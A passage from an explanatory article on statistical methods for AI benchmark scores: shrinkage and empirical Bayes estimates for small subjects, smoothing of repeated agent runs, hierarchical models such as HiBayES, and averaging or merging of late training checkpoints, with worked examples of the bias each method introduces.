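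Suppose the developer investigates every subject that scores below 55%. With ten items, the raw score would reveal the weakness 62% of the time and the shrunk score about 5% of the time. But shrinkage also reduces false alarms. A subject with a true score of 70% falls below the limit in 15% of evaluations on the raw score and in only 0.2% after shrinkage. That tradeoff might suit someone choosing which of 200 subjects to study first, but probably not someone checking drug doses, who would do better to write more items on that subject.

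The formula cannot distinguish an unusual subject from an unlucky one. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) makes this point about the Fay–Herriot model, which moves two areas with equally noisy data the same fraction of the way to the target. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a paper on educational tests, likewise criticises the usual practice of using one variance, here A, to set how far every area moves. The first paper's horseshoe prior is an alternative to the bell curve that shrinks small deviations strongly and large ones very little. It would not help much with ten items, because a 20-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which luck alone often produces.

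### Making the subjects add up to the total

Unequal weights also change the overall score, as in the earlier example with three groups. Suppose a model has a true score of 60% on each of ten subjects with ten items, and 72.5% on one subject with 400 items. Its true score over all 500 items is 70%. If an evaluator shrinks every subject toward 70% with A = 0.01, the small subjects rise by almost seven points on average and the large one barely changes, so the overall score rises to 71.3%.

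Statistical agencies face the same problem. A national survey may measure the national unemployment rate well, but shrunk county estimates will generally not add up to it. Agencies therefore adjust the county estimates until they do. (They call this benchmarking, which has nothing to do with AI benchmarks.) The simplest version adds the same amount to every estimate:

adjusted score = shrunk score + (overall raw score − overall shrunk score)

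*On estimation of mean squared errors of benchmarked empirical Bayes estimators* (Steorts and Ghosh, 2013) describes how the US Census Bureau uses this formula to make state estimates of child poverty match the national rate. For the 1997 data, Steorts and Ghosh calculate that the adjustment increased each state's mean squared error only slightly. They give two reasons for the adjustment: legislators may not accept local figures that contradict the total, and matching the total offers some protection if the statistical model is wrong.

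Another common method multiplies every estimate by the same factor. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013) points out that this ignores how precise each estimate was before the adjustment, and adding the same amount to every estimate has the same drawback. The example shows why this matters. The last row divides the correction in proportion to w × σ², the variance that remains after shrinkage.

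| | Each 10-item subject | 400-item subject | All 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 60.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| Average shrunk score | 66.8% | 72.4% | 71.3% |
| Same amount off every subject | 65.5% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| More off the less certain subjects | 61.9% | 72.0% | 70.0% |

The uniform correction restores the total but makes the large subject, which was almost right, 1.4 points too low. The uneven correction does much better here because the error came from the small subjects, but it will not always be better for each subject. *Two-stage Benchmarking as Applied to Small Area Estimation* (2013) explains that the total fixes the overall size of the adjustment, so a method that adjusts some areas less must adjust others more. So no sensible method is best for every area.

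A weak subject can also go unnoticed when the overall score is correct. If the drug-dose questions are ten of 500 items and their score is 13.5 points too high, the overall score rises by only 0.27 points. If another small subject is unusually strong, shrinkage lowers its score, and the two errors can cancel, leaving no error in the overall score.

### Intervals that hold on average

Confidence intervals don't necessarily show when a shrunk score is unreliable for a particular subject. In Fogliato and colleagues' tests, the 95% intervals around the shrunk scores were on average 20% narrower than those around the raw scores. On most datasets, the narrower intervals contained the true score at least 90% of the time when averaged over subjects, so the percentage could be lower for some subjects.

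The researchers built their intervals with a method from *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020). The ordinary empirical Bayes interval assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve around their predictions. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* shows that when this assumption fails, a nominal 95% interval may contain the true score only 74% of the time, even averaged over all groups. The shortfall stays below five percentage points if w is at least 0.3. The robust interval is wider, to allow for the bias that shrinkage introduces. With enough groups, it contains the true score at least 95% of the time on average, whatever the shape of the distribution.

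For the ten-item subject with a true score of 50%, the ordinary interval is the shrunk score plus or minus 16 points, and it contains the true score in only 62% of evaluations. The simplest robust interval, which uses only the variance of the true scores, extends 23 points each way and contains the true score in about 95%. But for a subject with a true score of 40%, the robust interval contains it only 63% of the time. Subjects whose true scores are close to their predictions have coverage above 95%, which offsets the lower coverage of other subjects in the average.

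No better formula could remove this trade-off. Armstrong and colleagues note that if an interval must contain the truth 95% of the time for each group separately, it can be at most 15% shorter on average than the usual interval around the raw score. Larger savings require lower coverage for the groups that the regression predicts badly, which are roughly the same ones for which shrinkage increases the mean squared error. The data do not directly show which groups these are. In the Facebook experiments described earlier, Dimmery and colleagues found that 90% of the message versions had coverage of at least 90%, and that the most extreme versions had the lowest coverage.

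As a partial remedy for people worried about a particular type of group, Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding that type to the regression. An evaluator could add a label for safety-relevant subjects. The target for these subjects would then reflect their own general level, and the intervals would hold on average among them, provided that true scores scatter around the predictions equally widely for safety-relevant subjects and the others. This still gives no guarantee for drug doses alone. A reader who needs that one figure should use the raw score and its ordinary interval, which is about 28 points either way with ten items. Fogliato and colleagues similarly say in their appendix that someone interested in only a few subjects should not choose the method that minimises average error over all of them.

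### Better targets

Later work has mostly improved the target toward which estimates are shrunk. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, study cases where an evaluator has a few correct labels in each group and a program's predictions for many more examples. They use the labels to correct the predictions, then shrink each group's corrected average toward the average prediction for that group. As in Fogliato and colleagues' formula, the averages of the noisiest groups move furthest.

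With a language model trained for the task, the first step cut the mean squared error on a collection of Amazon reviews from 24.3 to 6.3 thousandths. Shrinking the results toward the average of all groups left the error at 6.3, but shrinking them toward each group's own average prediction lowered it to 3.3. The final estimates were closer to the truth than the raw averages for 81% of the groups. Some of the other 19% are due to chance, since a noisy raw average is sometimes right by luck.

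Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, found the same pattern on AI benchmarks. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's model phi-4 on 34 task types from samples of about 27 items each, then checked the estimates against the model's results on all 9,324 items. The raw scores had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking them toward a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points once Kawano and colleagues accounted for how many earlier models had solved each item and let task types from the same benchmark influence each other more.

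This conflicts less with the 2024 results than it seems to. When Fogliato and colleagues gave every subject 20 items, the mean squared error fell by 16%, which reduces the typical error by only about 8%. Their target also contained little information about individual subjects.

A better target reduces the bias as well as the total error. If earlier models also scored 50% on drug doses, the prediction for a new model will be near 50% and shrinkage will do little harm. But if only the new model has the weakness, perhaps because its training went wrong, the earlier models' results will pull its score up and hide the weakness.

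Kawano and colleagues also studied 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. They divided the responses into 63 groups by model and type of conversation, and sampled about 108 ratings per group. The quarter of groups with the least precise raw averages also tended to have the lowest satisfaction, so shrinking them toward the overall average would have made some of the worst groups look better. Their preferred method instead predicted satisfaction from another AI model's ratings and from features of the conversation, such as response length. This method cut the average width of the intervals in that quarter of groups from 15 points to 7.

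To choose between methods without knowing the true values, Kawano and colleagues split the sample into five parts. They fit each method on four parts, compare its estimates with the raw averages in the fifth, and correct for the noise in those averages. Over 100 repetitions, the estimated error of the chosen method was about 7% above its true error, whereas without the correction it was four times too large. But the procedure scores a method on its error over all groups, weighted in the chatbot study by each group's number of responses, so a method that badly overrates one small group can still get the best score. An evaluator can give that group more weight, but if it has only ten labelled examples, the estimate of the method's error there will be very noisy too.

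## Agent tasks that are run several times each

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by browsing websites or editing files. Agent benchmarks tend to have few tasks, and evaluators often run each task several times. Four or eight runs give only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that fails all eight runs might succeed on a ninth, so some evaluators smooth each task's success rate before averaging across tasks.

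### One extra success and one extra failure

The simplest method counts one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for every task. If the agent succeeds in s of n runs:

smoothed rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With eight runs, a task that the agent never solves gets 1/10, or 10%, and a task that it always solves gets 90%. For someone who considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the first run, this estimate has the smallest expected squared error. It is also a case of shrinkage, because the same formula can be written as:

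smoothed rate = 50% + w × (raw rate − 50%), where w = n / (n + 2)

With eight runs, w is 0.8, so each task's score shrinks to 0.8 of its original distance from 50%. Because w is the same for every task, the average over tasks shrinks by the same factor. If the true average is 90%, the reported level is on average 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82%.

| Runs per task | Retained weight | Task never solved | True average of 90% | True average of 20% |
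|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 33% | 63% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 17% | 77% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 10% | 82% | 26% |
| 32 | 0.94 | 3% | 88% | 22% |
| 80 | 0.98 | 1% | 89% | 21% |

Running each task more times reduces the bias, but adding more tasks does not. If an agent always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other ten, its raw score is always 90%, so there is no noise between runs to remove. With eight runs per task, smoothing still lowers that score to 82%. The raw results can expose this gap, as a later section explains. Smoothing also makes progress look slower, since an improvement from 70% to 90% appears as one from 66% to 82%.

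For a single task with eight runs, smoothing lowers the mean squared error whenever the true success rate is between about 14% and 86%. Averaging over 100 tasks already cancels most of the noise, but it does not remove the pull toward 50% that smoothing introduces. If the true rate were 90% on every task, smoothing would cut the standard error of the average from 1.1 points to 0.85 but bias it downward by 8 points.

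In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend ranking language models with this smoother instead of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They ran 20 models up to 80 times on each problem of four mathematics competitions. For 11 of the models on one competition, the smoothed ranking settled after about 44 runs on average, against about 70 for the best version of pass@k. However, they also prove that smoothed scores rank models exactly as plain averages do, so the plain average has the same advantage over pass@k.

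The proof assumes that every model gets the same number of runs. If one agent has a true score of 90% and eight runs per task, its reported level is about 82%. A weaker agent with a true score of 85% and 80 runs per task is reported at about 84% and ranks above it.

The method also covers grading with more than two outcomes, by adding one imaginary result for each possible outcome. The reported level therefore depends on how many categories the evaluator divides failures into. If the outcomes are correct, wrong, refused and badly formatted, and only correct answers earn credit, a model with a true score of 90% averages 7.2 correct answers in eight runs and a reported score of (7.2 + 1) / (8 + 4), or 68%. With only two outcomes, the same answers give 82%.

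Hariri and colleagues also tried adding real results from an older version of the model to the imaginary ones. In simulations, a few old runs improved the ranking when there were few new runs. With 16 old runs per question, once enough new runs had accumulated, the ranking was worse than it would have been without the old ones. Old runs can also shift the estimated level substantially. If the old version scored 60% and the new one has a true score of 80%, 16 old runs and eight new ones give an estimate of about 65%.

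A smaller correction changes only the extreme rates. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran six reference models ten times on each question and reset rates of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, to avoid dividing by zero in later calculations. Adding one success and one failure to each set of ten runs would have moved those rates by more than eight percentage points.

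### Letting the data set the target

With partial pooling, the evaluator fits all the tasks together and takes the target from their results. One common version assumes that the tasks' true success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 100%. The distribution has a mean m and a concentration κ, and the estimate for a task is:

smoothed rate = (s + κm) / (n + κ)

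The retained weight is n / (n + κ). Adding one success and one failure is the special case with m = 50% and κ = 2. κ is large when the tasks have similar success rates, so each estimate moves a long way toward the mean, and small when the rates are spread out, with many near 0 or 100%.

In the example of 90 tasks always solved and ten never solved, the fitted mean is about 90% and κ is close to zero. With κ = 0.2, the success rate of a task never solved in eight runs is estimated at 2% instead of 10%, and the average stays at 90%.

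Unequal weights can still move the average, as in the earlier examples. Here the weights differ when some tasks have fewer runs, often because long tasks are expensive to run. For example, a model might succeed in 90% of runs on the easy half of a benchmark, with 16 runs per task, and in 30% on the hard half, with four runs per task. Shrinking each task's success rate toward 60% with κ = 2 would then raise the average from 60% to 63%.

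### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has built a software package for hierarchical statistical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as a hierarchy in which runs belong to items, items to subdomains, and subdomains to domains such as coding or reasoning. Estimates at each level can use information from the level above. The main motive is cost. According to UK AISI's summary of *HiBayES*, an agent often uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing to solve one task, so evaluators have to work with small samples.

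The paper's first example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The statistical model gives each domain its own log-odds of success, drawn from a bell curve around a shared centre. It estimates the centre from the data, with a weak prior at log-odds zero, or 50%. With this many items, shrinkage has little effect, so the estimates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning are close to the plain averages.

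The overall score changes much more. The plain average over all items is about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items, while the HiBayES estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues say the plain average overestimates overall performance, but the 12-point gap comes from weighting the domains equally, and averaging 47% and 84% by hand has the same effect. They acknowledge this but argue that the simple method would not give a reliable standard error. The right level depends on whether the evaluator wants the average over items or over domains.

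They also report that their intervals are much wider than the standard errors and attribute this to shrinkage. For the separate domains, the difference arises mostly because they compare 95% intervals with ranges of one standard error either side, which cover about 68%. The usual 95% interval around the raw coding score runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. The interval for the overall score really is wider, because results in two domains are weak evidence of how the model would do in a third.

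The choice of prior matters far more when data are scarce. In this example, the prior puts each domain only about 0.1 log-odds from the centre, which is 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Thousands of items outweigh that assumption, but with only 20 per domain, the retained weight would be about 0.05, and coding and reasoning would both come out at around 65%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, so anyone who follows that advice should widen this prior first. The paper also advises users to check, before fitting, that their priors imply plausible results.

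The agent example uses GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models, with up to ten runs per task at each setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every run or failed every run. Chance alone cannot produce this pattern if the tasks have similar success rates. If every task had a 50% success rate, all ten runs would have the same result on only about one task in 500.

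Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model for the GAIA results. It predicts a success rate from the AI model, the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning allowed, then lets the actual rate on each task vary around that prediction. A higher concentration, κ, means less variation. Suppose the prediction for a task is 50% and the agent fails all ten runs. With κ = 10, the mean of their prior, the estimate is 25%. With κ = 0.5, which suits all-or-nothing results better, it is 2.4%. The beta-binomial fitted the GAIA results better than a model with only coin-flip noise. They used it to estimate the effect of extra reasoning, and did not give an overall GAIA score to compare with the plain average.

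### From log-odds back to percentages

HiBayES shrinks log-odds, so converting the estimates back to percentages can change their average, as in the earlier example with two success rates. Whether the average rises or falls depends on the mix of tasks. For example, an evaluator might have four tasks, three easy and one hard, and shrink their estimates halfway toward their mean log-odds.

| | Each easy task | Hard task | Average of the four |
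|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 95% | 5% | 72.5% |
| Log-odds | 2.94 | −2.94 | 1.47 |
| Log-odds after shrinkage | 2.21 | −0.74 | 1.47 |
| Converted back | 90.1% | 32.4% | 75.7% |

The average log-odds stays at 1.47, but the average success rate rises by three points. Near 100%, a large change in log-odds changes the success rate by only a few percentage points, so each easy task loses five. Under the same rule, the hard task gains 27 points because it moves into the steep middle of the curve. With three hard tasks and one easy one, the average would fall from 27.5% to 24.3%. In both cases the average moves away from 50%, whereas adding one success and one failure pulls it toward 50%.

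Evaluators can avoid most of this shift by using the thousands of plausible values that Bayesian software produces for each task's log-odds. Converting each value to a percentage before averaging restores the spread that shrinkage removed from the central estimates. Averaging the log-odds first would give 81% here, almost 9 points too high.

### More scatter than coin flips

Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies how much results vary when agents repeat the same tasks. It uses AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark that *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) lists as having 108 tasks. Buran and Čadek start from the Rasch model, the S-shaped curve described earlier with a slope of 1. Ordinary practice treats each run as an independent coin flip with the success rate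 given by that curve. They found that results varied more than this on both benchmarks, and that adding the single parameter κ improved the fit markedly.

In a beta-binomial model, the variance of a task's raw success rate is:

variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1))

The first factor is coin-flip noise and the second is the extra scatter. With p = 50%, eight runs and κ = 4, the second factor is 2.4, which raises the standard error from 18 points to 27. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be 22 points. The extra scatter also makes it common for all eight runs of a task to succeed or all eight to fail. With p = 50%, this happens on fewer than 1% of tasks under coin-flip noise alone, compared with 22% for κ = 2 and 58% for κ = 0.5.

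Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, found the same thing on a third benchmark. This is not an independent check, because Buran and Čadek are co-authors, but it uses different data. Ten inexpensive language models looked for 95 known security flaws in real software, with four runs per flaw. Most of the flaws that a model found at least once turned up in only some of its four runs, so the extra scatter is not confined to all-or-nothing benchmarks. Simecek and colleagues compared statistical models by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Adding κ to the Rasch model improved the predictive score by 155 points (standard error 21). Letting the slope of the curve differ between flaws did not improve it further.

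The ranking of agents barely changed in Buran and Čadek's study, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but that measure would not detect a shift that moved every agent's level in the same direction. Their main finding is that standard methods substantially understate uncertainty. An evaluator who relies on those methods will too often declare one agent better than another, and may misjudge which tasks to run next.

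Underestimating the noise also shrinks the agents' scores too little. In the earlier example with τ = σ = 5 points, the raw scores have a variance of 50 and the best retained weight, w, is 0.5. An evaluator who assumes a standard error of 3 attributes only 9 of the 50 to noise and 41 to real differences, so w becomes 0.82. The average squared error rises from 12.5 to 17.6. The nominal 95% interval extends 5.3 points either way instead of 6.9 and contains the true score only about 80% of the time.

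This error reduces the bias in the reported scores of strong agents. An agent whose true score is 10 points above average gets a score that is 5 points too low with the correct weight, but only 1.8 points too low with the wrong one. Correcting the noise estimate makes scores more accurate overall but increases the bias for the best agent.

How much to shrink a single task's rate depends on what causes the extra scatter. An agent may have lasting strengths and weaknesses that one ability number does not capture, in which case its raw rate on a task is informative and a small κ correctly leaves that rate almost unchanged. But outside conditions can also make runs fail together. If a website is down during all eight runs, eight failures provide little more information than one, and the task's rate needs more shrinkage. Evaluators cannot separate these causes using runs from a single session,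 so they should spread the runs over several days.

### Small samples and the plain average

The best argument for these models is that they reduce error when data are scarce. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* used a hierarchical Bayesian model to measure how well language models resist adversarial prompts. With limited data, it reduced the average absolute error by 4% to 73%. The models also give sensible intervals where simple formulas fail. If an agent passes all eight runs, the usual standard error is zero, but treating all success rates as equally likely beforehand gives a 95% interval from 66% to almost 100%.

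*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES with three simpler methods. One of them, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly redraws whole groups of results and measures how much the score changes. As the amount of data varied, the bootstrap's estimates of the effect of reasoning on an agent benchmark changed four times as much as those of HiBayES. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a strong prior keeps estimates steady even when it pulls them toward the wrong value.

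A prior can even make the interval misleading. In the example of 90 tasks always solved and ten never solved, adding one success and one failure to each task's results gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 84%, although the true score on those tasks is 90%. More tasks would make the interval narrower without moving it toward 90%. An evaluator can correct this with Hariri and colleagues' formulas, which convert both the smoothed score and its standard deviation back to the scale of the plain average. With eight runs, the evaluator multiplies both the smoothed score's distance from 50% and the standard deviation by 1.25.

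Evaluators can also get realistic intervals without a prior. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only the runs makes intervals far too narrow because it ignores differences between tasks. It proposes resampling first the tasks within each app, then the settings in which the agent worked, and finally the runs. This widens the interval without changing the score. Miller's formula for new items, described earlier, also includes both sources of noise. Neither method works well with only a handful of tasks. Partial pooling is then worth the risk of bias, especially for estimates of single tasks.

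The statistical model seems to matter less than the prior. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares a beta-binomial model with one that puts a bell curve on the log-odds. In simulations with true success rates between 10% and 90%, the two models had the same bias and interval width. The beta-binomial was much harder to fit, and in the worst case its sampling software produced the equivalent of only seven independent draws. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes the evalstats toolkit, uses only methods without priors, but acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

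The plain average is the better choice for the headline score of a benchmark with a hundred tasks and the same number of runs per task. It is unbiased for those tasks and requires no prior, so no one has to justify one, and developers who evaluate their own agents can't choose one that inflates their scores. Hariri and colleagues warn that people could misuse their method by cherry-picking priors to exaggerate performance, and they ask anyone who chooses their own prior to document it.

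## Averaging the last checkpoints of a training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. Benchmark scores usually rise over a training run but fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so developers often average the scores of the last few checkpoints to get a steadier figure. This average combines different versions of the model, most of them weaker than the final one, whereas the previous section pooled repeated runs of a single model.

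Averaging the scores of the last k checkpoints is also a form of shrinkage. It moves the newest score toward the mean of the previous k − 1 scores, leaving the newest score with a weight of 1/k.

### Signal and noise

The main study of the practice is by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*. They collected 900,000 results on 30 benchmarks from 375 open-weight language models (the number in the abstract; the body of the paper counts 465). For each benchmark they calculate:

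signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over models trained with similar computing power

noise = standard deviation / mean, over the scores of one model's last n checkpoints

A benchmark separates good models from bad more easily when the gap between the best and worst models' scores is large relative to one model's typical jump between checkpoints. Among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio of gap to jump is 40 for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 0.9 for the coding benchmark MBPP. On MBPP, the typical jump is therefore larger than the gap.

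Heineman and colleagues distinguish this noise from the error that comes from having a limited sample of questions. Even with unlimited runs of every checkpoint, scores would still jump from one checkpoint to the next, because training changes the model between them. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models of different sizes and found that their answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong until late in training. The larger models were no steadier than the smaller ones.

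Whether to average these jumps away depends on what the score is for. A developer comparing two training datasets wants to know how good the resulting models typically are, so chance variation from the last few training steps is noise. But someone who uses the finished model gets one particular checkpoint, and that variation affects how well it performs.

### What averaging improved

Heineman and colleagues tested averaging on two kinds of prediction. In the first, a developer trains small models on 25 datasets and uses their ranking to predict how large models trained on the same datasets would rank. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs of datasets that rank in the same order at both model sizes. The second uses scaling laws, curves fitted to small models' results to predict a large model's score.

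Averaging the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks, or about seven more pairs. These figures use a smooth measure based on the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The paper's text reports improvement on all but two benchmarks, but its full results show small drops on six and no change on the mathematics and coding benchmarks.

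With ordinary scores such as accuracy, the gain on the 30-benchmark average was much larger, from 62% to 77%. This gain calls for some caution because no single benchmark changed by more than 2.3 points, and another of the paper's averages fell from 62% to 50%.

Averaging reduced the error of scaling-law predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's average score across 30 benchmarks from 1.03 to 0.86 points. The error fell on 20 of the 30 benchmarks, but the size of the change varied widely. On one set of school mathematics problems the error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points, while on a harder variant it rose from 27 to 84.

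Neither test could have detected a bias in the level of the scores. Decision accuracy depends only on rankings. In the scaling-law test, Heineman and colleagues also averaged the large model's checkpoints, so they compared one lagging score with another.

### How far the average lags behind

Suppose the underlying score rises by s points per checkpoint and reaches θ at the last one. The checkpoint j steps before the last then has an expected score of θ − js. Over the last k checkpoints, j runs from 0 to k − 1 and averages (k − 1)/2, so:

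bias = −s(k − 1)/2

If the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next and has standard deviation σ, its standard error in the average is σ/√k. Together these give:

mean squared error = σ²/k + s²(k − 1)²/4

The table uses s = 0.2 and σ = 1 point. The last column is for an alternative method, explained below, in which the evaluator fits a straight line through the checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | Bias of the average | Mean squared error, average | Mean squared error, fitted line |
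|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | −0.9 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 20 | −1.9 | 3.66 | 0.19 |

Averaging the last five checkpoints removes almost two thirds of the error but makes the estimated level 0.4 points too low. An average of the last 20 has almost no noise but is much less accurate than the last checkpoint alone. The best window here is four checkpoints. Averaging k checkpoints is worse than using only the last one when k(k − 1) exceeds 4σ²/s², which first happens here at k = 11.

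*Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) shows the same trade-off on a cyclical series. The typical forecast error was 122 when the forecast was the latest value, 102 when it was the average of the last five values, and 118 when it was the average of the last 19. Nau notes that a steady trend favours short windows, however noisy the series is.

A trend also distorts the measurement of noise. If the score is still rising by 0.2 points per checkpoint, the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints is about 2 points instead of 1, because it includes the rise. A benchmark on which models are still improving can therefore look noisier than it is. Developers use such figures to choose benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of open models, measured noise over 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and then dropped some benchmarks. One was the yes-or-no test BoolQ, on which models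 kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no.

### When the ranking survives

Two runs with the same slope have the same lag, so the lag cancels when an evaluator compares them. If run A ends at 60 and run B at 61, and both rise by 0.2 points per checkpoint, their 20-checkpoint averages are 58.1 and 59.1. Both averages are 1.9 points too low, but the 1-point gap between them is correct.

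If run B rises by 0.4 points per checkpoint instead, its average is 57.2 and it falls behind run A. With five checkpoints, run A averages 59.6 and run B averages 60.2, so B stays ahead. In general, the gap between two runs is off by the difference in their slopes times (k − 1)/2. Averaging always lowers the score of the faster-improving run relative to the other, and the faster-improving run is often the one a developer should continue. Slopes are likely to differ when one model is larger, has had less training or is further from the maximum score.

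*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. The study tested whether a short warm-up on artificial data, such as strings of brackets, makes language models learn faster. The researchers trained 12 pairs of models, one in each pair with the warm-up and one without, and averaged the scores of six checkpoints from the second half of training.

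Averaging was clearly useful on a grammar test. In half of the pairs, one model scored higher at the last checkpoint and the other scored higher on the average. In one pair, the warm-up seemed to add 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but it helped at only two of the six checkpoints, and the average showed a loss of 0.3 points.

On ten general benchmarks, the two methods agreed on which model was better in every pair but not on the size of the gain. Averaged over the 12 pairs, the warm-up added 1.6 points at the last checkpoint and 1.2 points over the whole window. The last checkpoint showed the larger gain in 10 of the 12 pairs, and noise alone would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 25. The gain was probably still growing, so the window average understates the gain at the end of training. Part of the growth may have come in the last tenth of training, when the learning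 rate, which sets the size of each training step, was falling. When Yamaguchi and colleagues omitted that phase, the average gain of their smallest models fell from 0.83 to 0.64 points.

### Correcting for the trend

The evaluator can detect this bias in the data because the scores are visibly rising, unlike the bias from shrinking a subject score toward a model's general level. If the slope s is known, adding s(k − 1)/2 to the average removes the lag without changing the variance. Nau similarly recommends adding a constant to each forecast.

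Usually the evaluator has to estimate the slope from the same noisy scores. The simplest way is to fit a straight line through the k checkpoints and read off its value at the last one. This removes the bias if the trend really is straight, but it raises the variance from σ²/k to:

σ²(4k − 2) / (k(k + 1))

With five checkpoints, fitting a line triples the variance from 0.2 to 0.6, so the line does worse than the plain average. Five checkpoints are too few to estimate the slope well. Its standard error is 0.32 points per checkpoint, larger than the slope of 0.2. With 20 checkpoints the standard error is 0.04, the trend is obvious, and the fitted line is more accurate than any plain average in the table.

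However, training curves tend to flatten. Suppose the score rises by 0.2 points per checkpoint for ten checkpoints and then stays level for ten. A line fitted to all 20 checkpoints ends about 0.5 points too high, while the average of all 20 is 0.55 points too low and the average of the last five is exactly right. An evaluator who extends a trend assumes that later versions are better, which is similar to the prior that newer releases should be better. That prior comes up again with Epoch AI's index. An evaluator should at least plot the curve before choosing a method.

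### Checkpoints that share their noise

Averaging k checkpoints reduces the noise by a factor of √k only if their noise is independent, and the noise in neighbouring checkpoints is often correlated. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, averaging five lowers the variance from 1 to 0.6 instead of 0.2. The mean squared error in the example is then 0.76 instead of 0.36, and the variance stays above 0.5 however many checkpoints are averaged. Part of the correlation is unavoidable because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. Noise that drifts slowly can also look like a trend and distort the fitted line.

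Heineman and colleagues assume checkpoints are independent when they calculate how many an evaluator needs to measure the noise. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026), a paper on estimating rare events with generative models, warns that consecutive checkpoints are often highly correlated and suggests using ones that are further apart. For a benchmark score, wider spacing brings older checkpoints into the average and increases its lag. An average of five checkpoints taken at every fourth save lags by 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 for consecutive saves, so spacing helps most when the curve is already flat.

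### Jumps that are not noise

Sometimes a jump in score between checkpoints reflects a real change in what the model does. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models simple sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by one whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 got 81% of such problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens (word pieces) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. At the middle checkpoint, it continued the pattern instead of working out the last sum.

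The average of those three scores is 54%, which describes none of the three models. The collapse is unlikely to be noise, because Wen and colleagues averaged their results over four random seeds and found that one more training step hardly changed the model's answers. Such differences can also persist through later training. After the same additional training in mathematics, a checkpoint that had done well on their tests scored 36% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while a later one that had done badly scored 30%.

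These tests were designed to expose this behaviour, and the same models were stable on ten common benchmarks. So averaging is still reasonable for a benchmark with small, frequent jumps. But if a developer plans to release one checkpoint, money is better spent on more items and more runs for that checkpoint than on scoring neighbouring checkpoints.

### Merging the models instead of the scores

Developers can also average the checkpoints' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and test the merged model. Nishida and colleagues show that if the checkpoints are close together, the merged model should score about the average of the checkpoints' scores. By that argument, the merged model would also lag behind the trend, but its score would not be biased, because the model exists and performs at that level.

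Merged models do somewhat better than the argument predicts. In Nishida and colleagues' tests of a 13-billion-parameter model, merging raised the overall score from 0.477 to as much as 0.483 in some settings, and made it steadier. One explanation, from *MaP* (2025), is that each checkpoint is an ideal model plus random noise in its parameters, and merging cancels part of that noise, so the merged model is closer to the ideal one.

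The gain from merging depends on the stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an open Nvidia model, found that merging added 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, and that the advantage nearly vanished as the rate fell toward the end. The Nvidia team tried three window lengths at each point and kept the best, which biases those figures slightly upward through the winner's curse. A merged model's score is fair to report only if the developer releases that model. Nvidia did so in effect, because the base model it chose for further training was itself a merge.

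### Choosing which checkpoints to report

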